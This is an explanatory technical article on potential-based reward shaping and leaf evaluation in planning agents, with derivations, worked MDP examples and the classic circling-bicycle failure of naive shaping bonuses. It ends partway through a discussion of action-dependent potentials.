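# Potential-based reward shaping and leaf evaluation in agents that plan with a model

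## What are reward shaping and leaf evaluation, and what problem does each solve?

Reward shaping and leaf evaluation are two techniques for building a designer's advice into a program that makes a sequence of decisions, where the benefit of a choice may appear only much later. In reward shaping, the designer adds extra rewards to the task's own, so that the program is rewarded for progress before it reaches the goal. This technique developed in work on programs that learn by trial and error. Leaf evaluation, which dates back to the first plans for computer chess, leaves the rewards unchanged. The designer instead supplies a rough score for the situations where the program's look-ahead stops.

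### Markov decision processes

Researchers usually state such problems as Markov decision processes. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the decision-maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each time step, the agent is in a state s, which describes the current situation, and takes an action a. It then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a) and receives a numerical reward R(s, a, s′). The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so a state must include whatever in the past still matters for the future.

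One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go back to its charger. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. Searching finds more cans than waiting, but it drains the battery, so the action that earns the most reward now can lead to a large penalty later.

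For this reason the agent's objective is a total over time. The total is the return, the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions):

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 counts as 100 on the first step, 90 on the second and 81 on the third. In tasks that are certain to end, γ may equal 1, which means no discounting.

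A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. The value function Vπ(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The optimal value function V*(s) is the expected return from s under the best policy. An agent that knew V* and the transition probabilities would need to look only one step ahead. For each action, it could add the expected reward to γ times the expected V* of the next state, then take the action with the highest sum. In most sizeable tasks V* is unknown, and both techniques help the agent act well without it.

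### Why a planner stops, and what it misses

A model-based agent chooses its actions by planning with a model of its environment, an estimate of P that a designer has supplied or the agent has learned. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis describe how such an agent plans. It builds a planning tree with the current state at the root. The root has a branch for each available action, and each action has a branch for each state it may lead to. The same branching repeats below each of those states. The agent works out which choices give the best expected return within the tree, takes the first action, and then builds a new tree from the state it reaches.

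The tree's size is a problem because it grows exponentially with depth. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that a typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give about 1,000 possibilities. A game of 40 moves by each side gives 10¹²⁰ lines of play. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Shannon also considered a dictionary with the right move for every position, but dismissed it because there are roughly 10⁴³ positions.

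The planner stops after some number of steps H, called the planning depth or horizon. The states where it stops are the leaves of the tree. Along each branch, the planner can add up only the truncated return, which is the first H terms of the sum above, and it treats all later terms as zero. This is harmless when all the leaves have about equally good futures, but otherwise the planner can choose badly even with a perfect model.

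Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a prize of 1 two steps to its left and a prize of 100 six steps to its right. Either prize ends the task, and there are no other rewards. Let γ = 0.9 and H = 3. The truncated return is 0.9 for going left, which reaches the small prize on the second step, and 0 for going right, which reaches no prize within three steps. The agent goes left, although the full return for going right is 0.9⁵ × 100, or about 59.

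### Scoring the leaves

Leaf evaluation is the usual repair. The designer supplies a leaf-evaluation function L, which gives a number to every state, and the planner adds the discounted score of the leaf to the truncated return. For a branch that ends in state s_H, the planner now compares

truncated return + γᴴL(s_H).

In the corridor, suppose L gives a state 10 points for each step it lies to the right of the start, and 0 otherwise. Walking right for three steps leads to a leaf with a score of 30, which adds 0.9³ × 30, or about 22, to the plan's value. This is more than 0.9, so the agent turns right. The estimate of 22 is far below the true 59, but the agent only has to rank its options correctly. With L = V* the estimate would be exact, because the third cell to the right is worth 81 and 0.9³ × 81 is about 59. Sorg and colleagues call V* the traditional ideal for a leaf evaluation because,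 if the planner computes its expectations exactly, V* completely makes up for the missing part of the tree.

Sorg and colleagues credit the method to Shannon, whose paper gives a practical example of L, written as f(P), a function of the position P. It counts material at the usual values of 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracts the opponent's total from the player's own. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point, and each legal move adds a tenth. A king counts 200, more than everything else combined, so that checkmate outweighs any other gain. Shannon offered the formula only as an illustration and called the half point and the tenth his own rough estimates.

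His simplest program, which he called type A, plays out every line to a fixed depth, scores the final positions with f, and works backwards, assuming that Black picks the move that makes f smallest and White the move that makes it largest. In his diagram, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. A Markov decision process has no opponent, so a planner averages over chance outcomes where Shannon's program minimises.

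Deeper search can make up for a less accurate score, and vice versa. In the game of Nim, where players take matches from piles, there is a simple, exact test of whether a position is won or lost, so a machine that uses it can play perfectly by looking one move ahead. Chess has no such known test. Shannon expected his type A program to play weakly, partly because it would search only three moves deep and partly because it would apply f in the middle of exchanges. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, f scores White as a queen ahead, even though that lead will disappear on the next move. He proposed using search to resolve captures and threats, and f to score advantages likely to outlast the lines the machine calculates. The role he gave f is still a good description of what a leaf evaluation is for.

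### Extra rewards along the way

Reward shaping began as a way to help agents that learn by trial and error, with no model or advice. Such an agent improves only when rewards distinguish its good actions from its bad ones. If the task's only reward comes at the end of a long chain of correct actions, the agent may take a very long time to reach it. The term "shaping" comes from experimental psychology. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues describe how B. F. Skinner trained a rat to push a lever. He had to reward any movement toward the lever, since the rat might take too long to discover the full action. Designers of learning agents similarly add a small reward for each step that seems to lead the right way.

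Such bonuses carry a risk because the agent maximises its total reward, even when that isn't what the designer intended. Sutton and Barto warn against using rewards to tell an agent how to reach its goal. They write that a chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. A program that earns points for captures may well learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

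The best-known failure of reward shaping comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which an agent had to learn to keep a simulated bicycle upright and, at the same time, ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned rewards while approaching the goal and received no penalty while moving away.

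Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the mistake with a numerical example. A bicycle has to pass through a short row of states to reach a goal worth 100. Every move that doesn't reach the goal, forwards or backwards, gives a reward of −1, and γ = 1. If each forward move along the row also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward and a move back earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 in total and return the bicycle to where it started. The agent can therefore always earn more by making another round trip before it finishes. The 100 points for reaching the goal give it no reason to stop, because they are still available after the next round trip.

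Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the effect on a 20 × 20 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. Their agent received a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, which was sensible because the goal lay below and to the right. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes, its performance got worse with practice, as it found a cycle of moves that collected the bonus indefinitely and stopped heading for the goal. The harm a careless bonus does depends on the task, however. When they gave the same kind of bonus to an agent balancing a pole on a moving cart, the damage was smaller, because the aim of that task is to keep going for as long as possible. The bonus still distorted the problem, because the agent received it for pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole leaned. A policy that held the pole perfectly upright, clearly optimal in the original task, received no bonus and was no longer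 the best.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to the form of the bonus, and proposed a form that avoids them. The designer first chooses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number, usually a guess at how good the state is. For a move from s to s′ the agent then receives, on top of the task's own reward, the bonus

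γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent generally receives a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and a penalty for moving to one with a lower potential. It no longer benefits from circling, because it loses any potential it gained by the time it returns to its starting state. In Klassen's example, the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still earns a bonus of 3, but a backward move now incurs a penalty of 3, so the round trip yields 3 − 1 − 3 − 1 = −2, the same as without any bonus. Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form keeps the task's optimal policies optimal, whatever function the designer chooses for Φ.

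Sorg and colleagues proved that for every leaf evaluation L there is an effectively equivalent potential-based reward, and vice versa, although the two techniques seem to have little in common. A leaf evaluation is applied once per branch, at the edge of the search, so it makes sense only for an agent that plans. A potential-based bonus is applied at every step, and it works even for an agent that has no model and never looks ahead. In the chess examples the two techniques even seem to conflict, because the count of pieces that Shannon used at the leaves is the kind of knowledge that Sutton and Barto want kept out of the rewards.

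## Why does the bonus depend only on where a plan starts and ends?

The equivalence that Sorg and colleagues proved follows from a few lines of algebra. When an agent adds up its potential-based bonuses along a plan, the potential of every state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel. Only the potentials of the first and last states remain in this telescoping sum.

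### Three steps, then H steps

Take a plan of three steps that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Each move from s to s′ earns the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The return discounts the second bonus by γ and the third by γ², so the three contributions are:

- Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Step 2: γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Step 3: γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) when it arrives in s₁ and loses γΦ(s₁) when it leaves. It gains and loses γ²Φ(s₂) in the same way. These terms cancel, so the total bonus is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

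This also explains why the bonus has a γ in front of Φ(s′) but not in front of Φ(s). The agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it one step later when it leaves, so the return discounts the loss by one more factor of γ. The γ in front of Φ(s′) discounts the gain by the same amount, which makes the two equal. Course notes from MIT (2022) give the same explanation.

For a plan of H steps, collect everything the agent gains on arrival:

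γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + … + γᴴ⁻¹Φ(s_{H−1}) + γᴴΦ(s_H)

and everything it loses on departure:

Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + … + γᴴ⁻¹Φ(s_{H−1}).

The two lines share every term except the last of the gains and the first of the losses. Subtracting the losses from the gains and adding the task's own rewards gives

shaped return = truncated return + γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀).

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives this derivation line by line and points out that it also holds for γ = 1. The derivation needs no assumptions about the rewards or the quality of Φ. Since −Φ(s₀) is the same for every plan that starts in s₀, the bonus can differ between these plans only through the end term γᴴΦ(s_H), which has the form of a leaf evaluation with L = Φ.

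The terms cancel only if the potential added on arrival in a state equals the one subtracted on departure. This matters when a designer or a learning program revises Φ while the agent is acting. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko showing that the sum still telescopes if each bonus uses the version of Φ current at departure for s and the version current at arrival for s′. If the agent instead arrives in a state rated 10 and leaves it rated 12, with γ = 0.9 and the arrival on the first step, then 0.9 × (10 − 12) = −1.8 stays in the total for that plan but not for plans that avoid the state.

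### An example with four states

The cancellation is easy to check in a small task. The agent starts in S and can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 1 and leads to A, where the agent gets no further reward. Going right gives a reward of 0 and leads to B. The only action in B gives a reward of 10 and leads to G, where the agent also gets no further reward. Let γ = 0.9.

Working backwards gives the optimal values. A and G are worth 0, and B is worth 10. From S, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so V*(S) = 9. If the designer chooses Φ = V*, the potential is 9 at S, 10 at B, and 0 at A and G.

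| Plan | Move | Task reward | Bonus | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | S to A | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 | −8 |
| Left | A to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Right | S to B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| Right | B to G | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

The bonus changes the two-step return from 1 to −8 for left and from 9 to 0 for right. Both returns fall by Φ(S) = 9 because both plans end in a state whose potential is 0, so the gap between them is still 8.

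The zeros in the shaped rewards for going right come from choosing Φ = V*. Klassen points out that this choice makes the optimal value of every state in the shaped task 0. A good move then has an expected shaped reward of 0, while the expected shaped reward for a bad move immediately includes everything the move loses. Here going left loses 8, and the agent sees that loss on the first step.

The cancellation also works when Φ is a poor guess. Suppose the designer gives S a potential of 2 and B a potential of −4, and leaves A and G at 0. Going right from S earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−4) − 2 = −5.6, which makes the better route look worse at first. The move from B to G then earns a reward of 10 plus a bonus of 4, or 12.6 after discounting, so the plan's shaped return is 7. Going left gives 1 − 2 = −1. Shaping has lowered both returns by 2, the new Φ(S), so the gap is still 8. B's misleading potential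 delays part of the reward for going right by one step but doesn't change the total.

Similarly, adding the same number c to every potential doesn't change how H-step plans rank, because it changes each plan's shaped return by (γᴴ − 1)c, whatever the starting state. The shift can still affect an agent that learns by trial and error, because its early choices depend on how the rewards it receives compare with its initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025) derived how such a shift can make shaping more effective for these agents without changing the designer's preferences among states.

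### Random moves and random policies

So far each plan has led to a known sequence of states. In general the environment may respond at random, and the policy may choose at random too. The identity holds on every trajectory separately, so it also holds for the average over trajectories, weighted by their probabilities:

expected shaped return = expected truncated return + γᴴE[Φ(s_H)] − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the middle states still cancel. The transition probabilities and the policy affect the total bonus only by changing how likely the plan is to end in each state.

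Suppose that going right from S now reaches B with probability 0.8 and slips to A with probability 0.2. The reward for this move is still 0. The potentials stay at 9, 10, 0 and 0, although 9 is no longer the optimal value of S. With probability 0.8 the agent reaches B and then G, for a shaped return of 0. With probability 0.2 it slips to A and receives only a bonus of −9, so the expected shaped return is −1.8. The formula gives the same answer, since the expected truncated return is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, the end term is 0, and 7.2 − 9 = −1.8.

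If the start state is also random, E[Φ(s₀)] replaces Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't influence where it starts, so this term is still the same for every policy.

### The route does not matter, but the length does

The name "potential" comes from physics. An object's gravitational potential energy depends on its height, so the energy needed to lift it depends on where it starts and stops, not on its route. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the analogy formally, treating states as the points of a graph and possible moves as the links between them. In this version, two finite trajectories are guaranteed to collect the same total bonus only if they have the same start, the same end and the same number of steps. The last condition comes from discounting and has no counterpart in physics. At γ = 0.9, the end term for a state with potential 10 is 8.1 if a plan reaches it after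 two steps and about 6.6 if it takes four.

Discounting also complicates the usual claim that an agent earns nothing by going in circles. When γ = 1, the bonuses around any loop add up to zero, and lecture slides from Brown University (2024) use this requirement to motivate potential-based shaping. When γ is below 1, a loop of n steps that starts and ends in s earns (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which has the opposite sign to Φ(s). With Φ(s) = −10 and γ = 0.9, for example, a loop of two steps earns 1.9. This is no reason to keep circling once the bonuses after the loop are counted.

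### Plans that never end

Let H grow without limit. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, meaning that its values never leave some fixed range, the end term vanishes. Suppose no potential is larger than 100 or smaller than −100, and γ = 0.9. After 10 steps the end term can still be as large as 35. After 50 steps it is at most about 0.5, and after 100 steps about 0.003. In the limit,

shaped return = return − Φ(s₀).

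The infinite series of bonuses adds up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. In the loop above, this total is 10. An agent that goes round once earns 1.9 and returns to s, where the remaining bonuses are again worth 10. Because they now begin two steps later, they count for only 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so going round leaves the total at 1.9 + 8.1 = 10. Bahrpeyma also notes that individual bonuses in a cycle may be positive, but no policy can raise its shaped return by looping.

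A grid example in the textbook chapter *Reward shaping* makes the constant visible. Its potential rises from 0 towards 1 as the agent nears the goal, and γ is 0.9. In a cell with potential 0.6, moving towards the goal earns 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.12. Walking into the wall leaves the agent where it is and costs 0.06. An agent that walks into the wall forever therefore collects −0.06 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −0.6. An agent that moves one cell towards the goal and then stands still forever collects 0.12, followed by −0.08 on every later step. Those later losses come to 0.72 after discounting, so its total is also −0.6. (The chapter gives the shaped value of an action as the original value plus Φ(s). The sign should be a minus.)

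Any Φ on a finite set of states is bounded, so the condition matters only when there are infinitely many states. Suppose an endless corridor has cells numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the potential of cell n is 1/γⁿ. A step to the right from cell n earns γ/γⁿ⁺¹ − 1/γⁿ = 0, so an agent that walks right forever from cell 0 collects nothing. An agent that stays in cell 0 loses 1 − γ on every step, which adds up to a discounted total of 1. The bonuses favour walking because the potential grows as fast as the discount shrinks it. Slower growth doesn't cause this problem. With a potential of 10 per cell, as in the corridor that illustrated leaf evaluation, the walking agent's end term is γᴴ × 10H, which still goes to zero.

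Jenner and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose γ is below 1, and some bounded bonus adds up to the same total along every endless path from a given state. Then the bonus must be potential-based. To see why, write −Φ(s) for the total from s. A path that begins with a move from s to s′ earns the bonus for that move and then γ times the total from s′, so

−Φ(s) = bonus − γΦ(s′),

and the bonus equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). No other form of bounded bonus can cancel along every endless path.

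### When there is no discounting, or the task ends

With γ = 1, the end term no longer shrinks. If an agent starts in a state with potential 0 and moves back and forth forever between it and a state with potential 3, its total bonus alternates between 3 and 0 and never settles. Some other condition has to determine the end term.

Klassen gives the usual conditions for the undiscounted case. The task has an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and where it earns nothing more. Every policy reaches that state with probability 1 from anywhere, and the state's potential is 0. The bonuses then add up to −Φ(s₀), as in the discounted case. Grześ allows for policies that never reach the goal, provided that the goal is reachable from every state and every other state yields a negative reward. In a finite task, the total reward of a policy that never reaches the goal then falls without limit,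 and bonuses from a bounded potential can't make up for that.

If γ = 1 and the task has a single end state, that state's potential doesn't have to be 0. In Klassen's bicycle example, the goal and the last state before it both have a potential of 9. If the bicycle starts at the beginning of the row, where the potential is 0, it collects a total of 9 in bonuses by the time it reaches the goal, however often it turns back. Problems arise when a task can end in states with different potentials, because the final potential then depends on what the agent does.

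This can also happen with γ below 1. If a task stops after five steps, the end term is γ⁵Φ(s₅), which has not had time to vanish. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to 0 in whichever state a trajectory stops, even if a time limit cut it off. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in trajectories that pass through it. The final bonus is then −Φ of the state before last, which cancels whatever the agent gained from rising potentials along the way or lost from falling ones.

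Another way to justify setting the final potential to 0 is to imagine that the agent stays in its last state forever and keeps receiving bonuses. If it reaches that state, s_T, at step T and γ is below 1, each further step earns a bonus of (γ − 1)Φ(s_T). The discounted sum of these bonuses is −γᵀΦ(s_T), which exactly cancels the end term, so the total is the same as with a final potential of 0.

The remedy has a drawback for an agent that learns from many short runs. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that all runs that fail to reach the goal then have the same return, so the agent cannot use returns to tell which one came closest. A planner has the same problem at the edge of its search, where setting the potential to 0 would remove the term that can serve as a leaf evaluation.

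### What happens if the designer leaves out the discount

In a task without discounting, the bonus is simply the difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). It is easy to carry this formula over to a discounted task by mistake. Over three steps, the contributions become:

- Step 1: Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Step 2: γΦ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Step 3: γ²Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The agent gains Φ(s₁) on arrival but loses only γΦ(s₁) on departure, so it keeps (1 − γ)Φ(s₁). It also keeps γ(1 − γ)Φ(s₂). Over H steps, the bonuses add up to

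γᴴ⁻¹Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ), summed over t = 1 to H − 1.

The last term depends on every state the plan visits between its first and last. In effect, the agent is rewarded for being in states with a high potential. At γ = 0.9, a round trip from a state with potential 0 to a neighbour with potential 3 and back now gives a bonus of 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3. The agent can repeat this trip, so the fault that sent the bicycle round in circles has partly returned.

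In the four-state example with Φ = V*, the two-step return for going right rises from 0 to 1, while going left still gives −8. The extra 1 is 0.1 × Φ(B). Going right still ranks higher, but only because B's potential is high enough. If the designer had given B a potential below −80, this extra term would have been below −8, and the agent would have gone left. With the correct bonus, B's potential would have cancelled, whatever its value.

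If the bonus leaves out the discount, even a slight overestimate of a state's value can keep the agent from finishing the task. Suppose the agent in B may also wait there for a reward of 0, and the designer gives B a potential of 11, which is slightly too high. Waiting is pointless, because the 10 points for moving to G lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay. Without the discount, waiting earns a bonus of 0, while moving to G earns 10 − 11 = −1, so the agent does best to wait forever and never collects the 10 points. With the correct bonus, each step of waiting earns 0.9 × 11 − 11 = −1.1, which makes waiting forever worth −11. Moving to G is still worth −1, so the agent moves on at once.

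## When does shaping keep the ordering of all policies?

An agent with unlimited look-ahead collects bonuses that add up to −Φ(s) on every path from s. A policy's value is an average of returns over such paths, so

shaped Vπ(s) = Vπ(s) − Φ(s)

for every policy π, good or bad, under the conditions on γ and Φ given above.

In the four-state task, where going left from S is worth 1 and going right is worth 9, a policy that tosses a coin in S is worth 5. Shaping with Φ(S) = 9 changes these values to −8, 0 and −4, which keeps both the ranking and the gaps between the policies. Klassen notes that shaping therefore also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy that falls 0.5 short of the best in the shaped task falls exactly 0.5 short in the original. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) argue in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it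 may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering and not just the top, because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy.

Shaping does not preserve ratios between the values of policies. The coin-tossing policy earns 56% of the best possible value in the original task, but with Φ = V* it earns −4 and the best possible value is 0, so the percentage is no longer meaningful. Shaping also does not preserve comparisons between different starting states. Starting in B is worth 1 more than starting in S in the original task, but both are worth 0 with Φ = V*.

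The same shift applies to single actions. Qπ(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and follows π afterwards. The advantage of a is Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), the amount the agent gains by taking a once instead of following π from the start. Shaping lowers both terms by Φ(s), so every advantage stays the same. Under the best policy, going left from S has an advantage of −8 with or without the bonus.

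Klassen's slides prove the result for the best policy without adding up any path. The optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action through the values one step later:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

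This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ as the action value. For γ below 1 the equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ is the optimal action value in the shaped task. The action that maximises it in s also maximises Q*, because Φ(s) is the same for every action.

### No other bonus is safe in every task

Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based bonuses are sufficient for keeping the best policies, and also necessary, because any other bonus leads to a suboptimal policy in some task. The necessity result holds only if the guarantee must cover every transition function and every reward function, which is why the abstract includes the proviso "unless further assumptions are made".

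A counterexample needs only three states. Suppose an agent in X can go straight to Z, where the task ends, or go there by way of Y. Write F(X, Z) for the bonus on the direct move. The detour collects F(X, Y) + γF(Y, Z). Let Δ be the amount by which the detour's bonuses exceed the direct one:

Δ = F(X, Y) + γF(Y, Z) − F(X, Z).

If Δ were 0 for every choice of X and Y, then F(X, Y) would equal F(X, Z) − γF(Y, Z). Setting Φ(s) = −F(s, Z) turns this into γΦ(Y) − Φ(X), so the bonus would be potential-based after all. A bonus of any other form must therefore have a Δ different from 0 somewhere. Say it is positive, and let the task pay a reward of Δ/2 for the direct move and nothing for the others. The direct move is better by Δ/2 in the original task, and the detour is better by Δ/2 once the agent also receives the bonus. If Δ is negative, a reward of −Δ/2 on the first step of the detour has the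 same effect. (A bonus may also depend on which action the agent used to get from X to Y. Then a reward of half the difference, paid for the action with the smaller bonus, reverses the agent's choice.)

The undiscounted bonus Φ(s′) − Φ(s) fails in this way. If γ = 0.9 and the potential is 10 at Y and 0 at X and Z, going from X to Z through Y earns a discounted bonus of 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, while going directly earns 0. An agent offered a reward of 0.5 for going directly will therefore go through Y instead.

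Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) modelled their necessity proof on this argument in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, which extends the theorem to tasks with several players. In these tasks, shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Each player may have a private potential function. The result holds because, once the other players' strategies are fixed, each player faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and shaping does not change that player's ranking of strategies.

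Jenner and colleagues showed that the guarantee doesn't have to cover every transition function, and that a much smaller set is enough. They suppose that the designer knows which moves are impossible, for example that a robot on a grid never jumps diagonally, but knows nothing else about the probabilities. Potential-based bonuses are still the only safe ones if the allowed moves have what they call distinguishing actions: whenever a state can lead to two different next states, two different actions can lead to them, so the agent controls where it goes in some possible environment. Without such control, requiring the bonus to be potential-based would be too strict. For example, an agent with only one action per state has a single policy, so no bonus can change the ordering of its policies.

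A task with no rewards gives a quick argument for their result. All policies tie in that task, so a bonus that keeps every optimal policy optimal must leave them tied. If two endless paths from the same state earned different total bonuses, an agent that could choose between them would do better on one, which would break the tie. The totals must therefore agree on all paths from a given state, and as shown above, only potential-based bonuses achieve that. In this task, a bonus that is not potential-based only makes the agent prefer some equally good policies to others. It does more harm in the three-state counterexample, where it makes the agent choose a bad policy.

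### A proof that counts visits

Grześ gives another proof of sufficiency, which follows no path and uses no Bellman equation. It treats planning as a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are numbers λ(s, a), the discounted count of how often the agent takes action a in state s. A visit at step t counts as γᵗ. The expected return of a policy is then

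Σ λ(s, a) P(s′|s, a) R(s, a, s′), summed over s, a and s′.

The planner can't choose these numbers freely, because an agent has to get to a state before it can act there. If μ(s′) is the probability that the agent starts in s′, the constraint for each s′ is

Σ λ(s′, a′) = μ(s′) + γ Σ λ(s, a) P(s′|s, a).

The left side, summed over a′, is the discounted number of visits to s′. The right side counts the starts in s′ and the discounted arrivals from elsewhere.

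Now add the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the rewards. Its first part contributes Φ(s′) for each discounted arrival in s′, and by the constraint the number of these arrivals is the number of visits minus μ(s′). Its second part costs Φ(s) for every visit to s. Writing n(s) for the visits to s, the bonus adds

Σ Φ(s)[n(s) − μ(s)] − Σ Φ(s)n(s) = −Σ μ(s)Φ(s).

The potential terms for the states visited after the start cancel, and the remaining term depends only on where the agent starts. That term doesn't depend on λ, so it can't affect which λ the planner prefers.

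The coin-tossing policy in the four-state task gives a small check. Its discounted visit counts are 1 for S and 0.45 for B, because it reaches B half the time and one step later. With Φ at 9 in S and 10 in B, shaping adds 4.5 for arriving in B and subtracts 9 for leaving S and 4.5 for leaving B. The total is −9, which equals −Φ(S), as expected for a start in S.

Grześ points out that this calculation can also produce any number of counterexamples, whereas earlier proofs of necessity relied on hand-made tasks like the one with X, Y and Z. With a bonus of any other form, the λ's generally stay in the sum, and one can choose transition probabilities that make them matter.

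### What a designer gains by knowing the environment

The same sum shows why other bonuses may do no harm in one particular environment. If the expected bonus, Σ P(s′|s, a)F(s, s′), is the same constant c for every state and action, the agent collects c per step on average whatever it does, so its policy doesn't change, even if F varies a good deal between next states.

Suppose that, in the version of the four-state task where going right from S reaches B with probability 0.8 and slips to A with probability 0.2, we add 10 points when the agent goes right and lands in B, and subtract 40 when it goes right and slips. The expected bonus for going right is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, so every policy keeps its value. The bonus is not potential-based, because an agent that reaches A by going left loses nothing. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, which moves reward between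 the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

Whether this bonus is safe depends entirely on the figure 0.8. If the chance of slipping rises to 0.5, the expected bonus for going right becomes −15. Without the bonus, going right would still be worth 4.5, against 1 for going left. The bonus lowers the value of going right to −10.5, so the agent goes left.

A designer who cares only about the best policy has even more freedom. Suppose S also had a third action worth 5. A penalty of 6 on that action would leave going right as the best choice but move the third action from second place to last. Skalse and colleagues describe every change that keeps the optimal actions the same. The designer may choose any new value function Ψ for the states, then adjust the rewards so that each optimal action is worth exactly Ψ(s) and every other action is worth less, by any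 amount.

Keeping the whole ordering is far more restrictive. Skalse and colleagues left open which changes achieve it. Skalse and Abate found the answer, which *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates. In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if some combination of potential-based shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other. Rewards in unreachable states make no difference. The constant bonus c qualifies because it is potential-based shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

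### Potentials that change, or that depend on the action

Devlin and Kudenko's result, mentioned earlier, allows Φ to change while the agent learns. At any time t, the bonus lowers the value of every action in s by the same amount, Φₜ(s), the potential of s at that time.

Potentials that depend on the action are more delicate. They are attractive because advice is often about actions, such as "brake here" or "turn left at the door". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed in 2003 a potential Φ(s, a) with the bonus

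γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The bonuses still cancel along a path, but now the value of action a falls by Φ(s, a), which differs from one action to another. The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares its options.

Forgetting this step can make an agent do the opposite of what a designer recommended. In the original four-state task, suppose the designer recommends going right from S by giving that action a potential of 10 and setting all other potentials to 0. The shaped value of going right is then 9 − 10 = −1, while going left is still worth 1, so an agent that simply maximises its shaped return goes left. If it adds the potentials back, it compares 9 with 1 and goes right. It also goes right at the start, when its learned values are all 0, which is how the advice speeds up learning.

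A later method had a problem with this correction. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted designers to be able to specify any bonus directly and have the program translate it into potentials. Their agent learns a second value function Φ(s, a) alongside its main one, with the negative of the designer's bonus as the reward, and uses the changing estimates of Φ as its potential. Once Φ has settled, the resulting shaping bonus equals the designer's bonus on average. They calculated that the agent had to add back only Φ₀(s, a), the potential at the start of learning, so no correction seemed necessary if Φ₀ was set to 0.

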